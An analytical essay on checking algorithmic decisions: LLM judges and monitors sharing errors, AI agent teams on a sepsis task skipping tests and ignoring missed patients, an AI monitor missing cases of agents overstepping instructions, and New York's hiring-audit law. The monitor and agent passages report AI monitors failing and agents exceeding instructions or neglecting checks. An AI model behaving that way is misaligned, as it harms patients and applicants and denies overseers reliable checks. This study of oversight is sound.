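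In one case, a large Qwen model graded a much smaller Qwen model's answers as 71% correct and a Llama model's as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A city that buys its scoring software and its monitor from the same family of models should therefore expect the monitor to be lenient.

Buying monitors from different companies helps less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Random guessing is a slightly unfair baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Still, if a tempting option misleads both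 monitors, the second fails to catch the first one's error.

Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so this isn't an error rate. Still, if one employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can't count on a different result from the next employer's software.

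Statisticians can express such overlap as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already labelled by 100 people. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best single model on 71.8%.

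The people often disagreed about these sentences, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority's, so some of the shared errors may just reflect hard cases. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's poor result.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. If the two monitors in the earlier calculation overlapped this much, they would leave about 300 errors instead of 50.

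Mixing strong models with weaker ones reduced the overlap. Adding five small open models to six leading ones took the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, but this didn't always improve its decisions. On general questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On safety questions, it did better than those three, with 71.3% right compared with 68.0%. Either difference could be due to chance, since there were only 400 comparisons on general questions and 300 on safety.

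Ruth Dacey's city might gain more from giving its monitor different evidence than from choosing a different model. Any model given an income figure of 260 euros will flag a conflict with the tax record. A fairly ordinary model that also reads the scanned paper form could detect that Ruth wrote 1,260, and could run the same check on every other claim.

### When every agent leaves it to the others

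Companies also divide work among several AI agents, which might catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

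With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and at most about 5 for two less capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a team will do.

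Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix this when they did notice. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. Another Claude model identified the behaviours by reading the transcripts, so the explanation depends on an AI judge. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

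Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently. How far the teams failed is also debatable, since software that treats fewer patients comes closer to the spending limit. But a missed case of sepsis was fatal under the task's rules, and few hospitals would want the balance between treatment and spending to depend on how many agents wrote the software.

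If Ruth's city used one agent to read forms, another to check tax records and a third to write refusals, each could do its job correctly while nobody checked whether the refusal made sense. The city would need to have one agent, or preferably one official, check each refusal and have the power to stop it from being sent.

### Asking an AI whether the AI is right

The Etzionis left the final say to people. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge an AI that knows more than they do. The researchers asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right on three of the four. Participants knew it was usually but not always right.

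Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning the AI, still below the 75% they would have got by always accepting its answer. Some first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This helped when the AI was wrong, but didn't make them significantly more accurate overall.

The second study gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. After seeing the AI's answer to a question, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the same AI. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without.

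After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who finds that two of the AI's five claims are true may take this as support for the AI's conclusion, even though the mistake is in one of the other three. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

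Another ten people did the research without any AI and were right 73% of the time. The best two scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, but the worst two did very badly. Ten people are too few to show whether the AI's answers did harm.

The AI models in these studies are old, and the participants were mostly not experts. Better models would make fewer errors, but I suspect people would then find it even harder to stay suspicious. It would be sensible for reviewers to finish their own research before they see the AI's answer, though Recchia and colleagues didn't directly test whether the order matters.

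### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor's error rate depends on the cases used to test it. In Anthropic's first published tests of its AI monitor, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The 17% represents about nine cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

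The 52 real cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it had been flagged afterwards. So the test couldn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed, which are the ones where a monitor would be most useful. Anthropic advises against using the check to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that in 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents involving AI systems, neither live monitoring nor the organisation's evaluations had flagged the failure. Failures that monitors catch early probably never become public, so the share of all failures that both miss is likely to be lower.

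If another AI checks the monitor, something has to check that AI too. Having the models check one another in a ring, like Hurwicz's circle of guards, doesn't solve this problem, because models with the same blind spots can approve one another's errors without colluding. At some point, someone has to compare the monitor's verdicts with evidence that doesn't come from a similar model.

One way to test an AI monitor is to plant errors in the claims it reviews, as Rahman proposed for human monitors. This is cheap with software, because the city could run 1,000 altered claims overnight without paying anyone to review them. But people can plant only the errors they think of, and a monitor may be much worse at catching the others.

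A random sample can find errors that nobody anticipated. In the earlier example, the monitor that leaves 500 errors approves about 95,500 decisions, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five errors. A sample of the same size from the monitor that leaves 2,500 errors would contain about 26. The city could therefore tell a good monitor from a bad one by checking 1% of its decisions, as long as the checkers can find out the right answers. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that several judges share.

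The results also let the city estimate its overall error rate from the monitor's flags, which is the idea behind *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. In the simplest version,

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

A monitor that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions will flag 5,450 of the 100,000. The formula gives an error rate of (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 5%, which is correct. But if the forms change and the monitor now catches only half the errors, it will flag 3,450, and the same formula will give about 2.8%. The city would wrongly conclude that its decisions had improved, so it needs to repeat the sample regularly.

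People can also focus on cases where dissimilar models disagree. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and sending all of those to a person would have caught about 250 of the 280 pairs the majority got wrong. The judges were unanimous on the other 319 pairs and wrong on about 29 of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models. Their majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%, so at least one model was right on most of the questions the majority got wrong.

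Disagreement between the models won't reveal errors they all share, so the city would still need to phone a random sample of applicants, including some whose claims every model agreed on.

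## Who checks the regulators and public agencies?

A city may never test its software or phone the people it refuses unless a law requires it to and somebody enforces that law. The enforcer can also be careless or short of staff. New York City's law on hiring software is a useful case because outsiders have examined it at every level. Employers use the software, private auditors test it for bias, and a city agency enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who examines how public bodies spend money and do their work, has audited the agency.

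### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

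The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes auditors who helped build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker. But the agency doesn't approve auditors, and even a bad audit result doesn't oblige the employer to stop using the tool. Other laws, enforced by other bodies, forbid discrimination.

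The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test.

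Suppose two employers buy the same ranking tool. The first weights the tool's score at 40% and an interview and a written test at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score at 30% and the other two at 35% each, so it doesn't need one, although a low score can still keep an applicant from getting the job. Applicants can't see these weights, and managers may not follow the weights in a manual.

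Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says a company can properly say the law doesn't apply as long as human managers play the predominant role. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people made every choice themselves but still usually followed severely biased recommendations. Under this generous exemption, an employer whose managers did the same could argue that it needed no audit.

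### Missing audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were obeying the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit and 12 a notice.

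These numbers don't measure how many employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might have hidden the audit so well that the students missed it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The sample also consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

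An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuous violation would be at most $547,500 a year. If the chance of being fined that amount were one in 100, the average cost would be $5,475. Publishing a low impact ratio, however, could give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination claim. In a companion study, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

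The audits that employers did publish were mostly favorable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues found were below 0.80, the usual American benchmark. Auditors interviewed for the companion study thought many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, would fall below it. Employers may therefore be publishing mainly their good results, although Wright and colleagues can't prove this from the published audits alone.

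The law may still have had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly its recruiters choose without the tool, and nobody has to report that.

### What the published audits contain

In a later and larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of the audits. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. This took hundreds of hours because the city has no central collection. Some employers had also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so the old results were lost to anyone who hadn't saved a copy.

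In this collection, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This can be consistent with the other study's nine low ratios out of 386, because that study counted individual ratios rather than audits. Its 386 ratios came from 13 different reports, or about 30 per report, so the nine low ones could have come from as many as nine reports. An audit with 30 ratios is also quite likely to contain a low one by chance, especially if some of the groups are small.

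Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, of most applicants. Suppose a tool passes 50% of white applicants, the most selected group, and 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%. The impact ratio is 0.90. But another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 90 / 300 = 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool passed them all, the rate would be 190 / 300 = 63%, and the ratio 1.27.

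When Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits provided almost no information about the tool in use. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and the city sets no standard for that data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually be similar across groups, so that audit did not test the tool. An employer using a tool for the first time can also rely entirely on other companies' data, even if it plans to set a much higher pass mark than they did.

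Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in audits that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had published for HireVue tools. Pooled data could legitimately explain this, but readers can't tell how much of the data behind each result came from the company that published the audit.

### The Comptroller audits the agency

In December 2025 the Comptroller's office published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt describe the findings in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which performed the HireVue audits with the identical results and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement, but their summary agrees with those of law firms that don't sell audits.

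The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. Although these are not proven violations, the gap is hard to attribute to differences of judgement, particularly since the department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

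The department took the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The lists included only companies with published audits, so the department didn't check employers that had published nothing, which probably had more to hide.

The department relied on complaints about those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One operator advised the supposed victim to complain to the employer.

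Better call handling wouldn't solve this. The department's guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. Applicants normally learn about a tool only from the employer's notice, so they are least able to report the employers that break the law most completely by giving no notice at all.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first point is weak, because a department that mostly waits for complaints, and loses most of the calls, would see little evidence even if violations were common. The second is fairer, because a city council can pass an ambitious law without funding inspectors to enforce it.

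The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, train staff, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and ask the technology office for help. But it wouldn't study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or commit to a full investigation of the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These recommendations were probably the most likely to expose employers that had published nothing.

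Timko and Schmidt say that the law allows a more active approach, while Wright and colleagues say that it gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Either way, the department could read a company's website without any special power, as the students did.

### What has changed since

The department now has a more aggressive leader. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of about 450. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, which would give in-house expertise to a department that once failed to ask for technical advice.

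On 1 October the department and two other city agencies declared that a business can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. The department has since proposed a rule to that effect. The declaration and the proposed rule reflect Deborah Johnson's view of accountability.

It is too early to say whether any of this will improve bias audits. The department's largest recent case, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay, but one of its terms would suit hiring software. DoorDash must provide a system for workers to send trip details directly to the department, so that the department doesn't have to rely on the company's account. Job applicants could similarly report where they applied and what happened, and the new division could look for employers whose results seem odd.

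It is also unclear how much credit the Comptroller deserves. He could recommend changes but not order them, and the new mayor took office within weeks of the audit. The extra staff may have resulted more from the election, which was mostly about other issues, than from the audit.

### The city's own software

The Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, has also examined New York City's use of algorithms on its residents. In 2023 his office found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in a sample of city agencies, including the police and the children's services agency. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on the follow-up, published that August. The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks, but it had only partly carried out the recommendations. It still had no complete list of its AI tools, no consistent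 standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Some risk assessments were voluntary.

New York City publishes an inventory of its agencies' algorithmic tools every year. In the latest edition, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), 19 agencies reported 86 tools, 56% more than the year before. The police department, which has tens of thousands of staff, listed three. Another 39 agencies took part and reported none. Many of those zeros may be accurate, since a tool counts only if it affects decisions that matter to the public. But agencies report on themselves, much as employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies, so readers can't tell from the inventory what was left out.

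Some of the entries are informative. The children's services agency explains that it uses a model to select about 3,000 of its 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality check, that it trained the model on its own records from 2012 to 2022, and that neither the investigators nor the reviewers see the scores. A parent's lawyer could learn from this that the score shouldn't have influenced the investigator. The entry omits how often the model picks the wrong cases.

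### How complete are public registers?

National governments also struggle to get agencies to report on themselves. In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner published a review of 23 federal agencies, only four of which (17%) said they used automated decisions. Some of the other 19 may have had nothing to disclose, but someone who received a decision from one of them couldn't have known whether that was true.

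From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require agencies and many businesses to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect a person, if software uses personal information to make them or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. This is broader than New York's test, because software can contribute substantially without outweighing every other factor. But each organisation will again judge for itself whether the duty applies. A privacy policy also describes decisions only in general, so someone like Ruth Dacey won't learn from it that a score led to her refusal.

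After the childcare benefits scandal, the Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, where anyone can search for the algorithms a public body uses. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and performance, carried out a rare test of the register's completeness by asking central government bodies directly about their AI systems. It counted 433 systems, of which only 5%, or roughly 22, were in the register.

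Registration wasn't compulsory for most of these systems, and some were still experiments, so the 5% doesn't mean that agencies had illegally concealed the rest. The register has also grown since. But the comparison suggests that a register is much more useful when an independent body regularly checks it against another source. Purchase records would be a good one because they probably include tools that agencies forgot to register.

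### Making the agency prove its case first

These measures apply mainly to systems that an agency has already chosen. Ben Green, who criticised laws that rely on human reviewers, proposes involving the public earlier, through "institutional oversight". Under this proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that any human review it plans will work. The public must then be able to examine this justification, and the agency may adopt the system only after a democratic body approves it.

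In the first stage, Ruth's city could compare the 500 decision trees with a ten-line points card on last year's claims, and give officials some files with planted typing errors. Officials who saw only the score would have missed nearly all the errors, and the city would have learned this before it refused anyone's claim. In the second stage, the city council would vote on the system after hearing from people who receive help with rent.

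Amsterdam came close to trying this with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in a joint 2025 investigation. The city tried hard to be fair. It chose a model that people could interpret, used 15 facts about each applicant, and left out nationality and gender. It also hired outside consultants and sought the views of its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits.

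Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The city adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, which greatly reduced the gap. In a 2023 pilot on new applications, the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging more Dutch nationals and women. The model also did no better than the city's caseworkers. The city abandoned Smart Check that November, after spending about 500,000 euros.

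This example supports the first half of Green's proposal. The city tested whether the model worked and stopped when the evidence was bad, which the Robodebt department never did. The example also shows that the evidence has to include a trial on new cases, since the adjusted model had looked acceptable on old ones. If the city had skipped the pilot to save money, it would have adopted a biased model in good faith.

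Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed Smart Check before the pilot, partly because its members objected to treating applicants as suspects, but the city went ahead anyway. The city later stopped the model because of the pilot's results, not because of objections from the people it would have judged. If the model had passed its tests, they would probably have had to accept it. Green's proposal requires public approval as well as consultation, so the Amsterdam case shows that an advisory body is a poor substitute for public approval, not that public approval fails.

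Public approval has its own weaknesses. A council might approve a harsh fraud model if most voters don't claim benefits. The agency also writes the justification, and few councillors could spot a misleading comparison, so someone independent would need to check it. If caseworkers are more biased than a proposed model, delaying the model to collect evidence about it will also harm people, and no comparable rule requires evidence about the caseworkers. The best response is probably to run the same test on both, as Amsterdam did in its pilot.

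### Courts and auditors

When an agency adopts a bad system anyway, courts have the strongest powers to stop it. They can demand documents and cancel decisions, but only after somebody sues. Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue over a missing audit. The POWER Act, which Mamdani announced in October 2026, would let individuals and non-profits sue businesses over unlawful practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). If it passes and covers bias audits, applicants will depend less on the department, but they will still need to find out that an employer used a tool.

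An agency can also keep a weak case from reaching judges by conceding to the few people who sue. Even when judges see all the evidence, they can get the law wrong, as the Dutch Council of State did for years in childcare benefits cases.

A government can weaken enforcement of a law without repealing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice excludes one group more than others without any proof of intent. A low impact ratio would support such a case. That December, New York State wrote disparate impact into its own human rights law, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. Rejected applicants in New York therefore lost most of the federal agencies' help but could still turn to the state, which left them better off than applicants in states without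 such a law. This is a practical argument for Laux's principle that no single body should hold all the power to oversee.

Ombudsmen and public auditors can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue. They can usually see internal files and look for patterns across thousands of cases, but they can't force agencies to accept their recommendations. Australia's health department merely "noted" the Ombudsman's main recommendation on aged care, and New York's department rejected the Comptroller's most awkward ones. They also depend on honest answers, which the Robodebt officials didn't give, and they are vulnerable if the government they investigate controls their budgets. The Comptroller is better protected because he belongs to the state government, and the city neither appoints nor pays him. He has also criticized the state government. A 2025 audit found that state agencies were largely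 on their own in regulating their use of AI (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*).

### Legislators, the press and voters

Legislators, unlike auditors, can change the law or withhold money. But the organisations they mean to regulate also have access to them. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying helped shape which tools Local Law 144 covers. The exemption for tools that aren't the most important factor in a decision may therefore be more a success for employers and vendors than a mistake by the drafters.

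Lawmakers can also create an overseer and then lose track of whether it is operating. In 2025 the City Council required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. City & State reported that City Hall said in summer 2026 that it had budgeted for six posts, but had announced nothing more by late August. Those six people would have to assess at least 86 tools, plus any that agencies haven't reported.

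Connecticut has passed a law, effective from October 2027, that draws on New York's but requires employers to notify applicants instead of auditing their tools, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Notices cost less than audits and would have helped with complaints in New York. But it seems wrong to drop audits because New York's were poor, since Wright and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues both suggest ways to fix them. A law requiring audits could cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it, and employers could send their audits to a public archive that keeps old ones.

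Researchers and journalists have no legal powers, but in New York the department based its review on researchers' lists. They need documents, and a company can remove a report from its website the day a reporter asks about it. Their scrutiny is also hard to sustain. The search for New York's audits relied on students in a class earning extra credit and people at a civil liberties group who had spare time, and no one is required to fund another search.

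Whistleblowers can see information that isn't in any published document. Colleen Taylor, at the department that ran Robodebt, and Sandra Palmen, at the Dutch tax authority, both warned their superiors, who had strong reasons to ignore them. Employees in that position need to be able to report to someone outside the agency who has the power to demand the files and protect their jobs. Otherwise they have to choose between keeping quiet and breaching their duty of confidentiality.

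Voters, Hurwicz's top-level guardians, are the last check on public agencies. Even those who care how a benefits office treats people have to choose between parties with positions on everything from taxes to schools, so a badly run office rarely decides an election. In March 2021, two months after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, the prime minister's party came first again and he stayed in office. The pandemic dominated that campaign, so the result doesn't show that voters approved of what had happened to the parents. But a minister could reasonably have concluded from it that voters wouldn't punish him for leaving an awkward memo unread.
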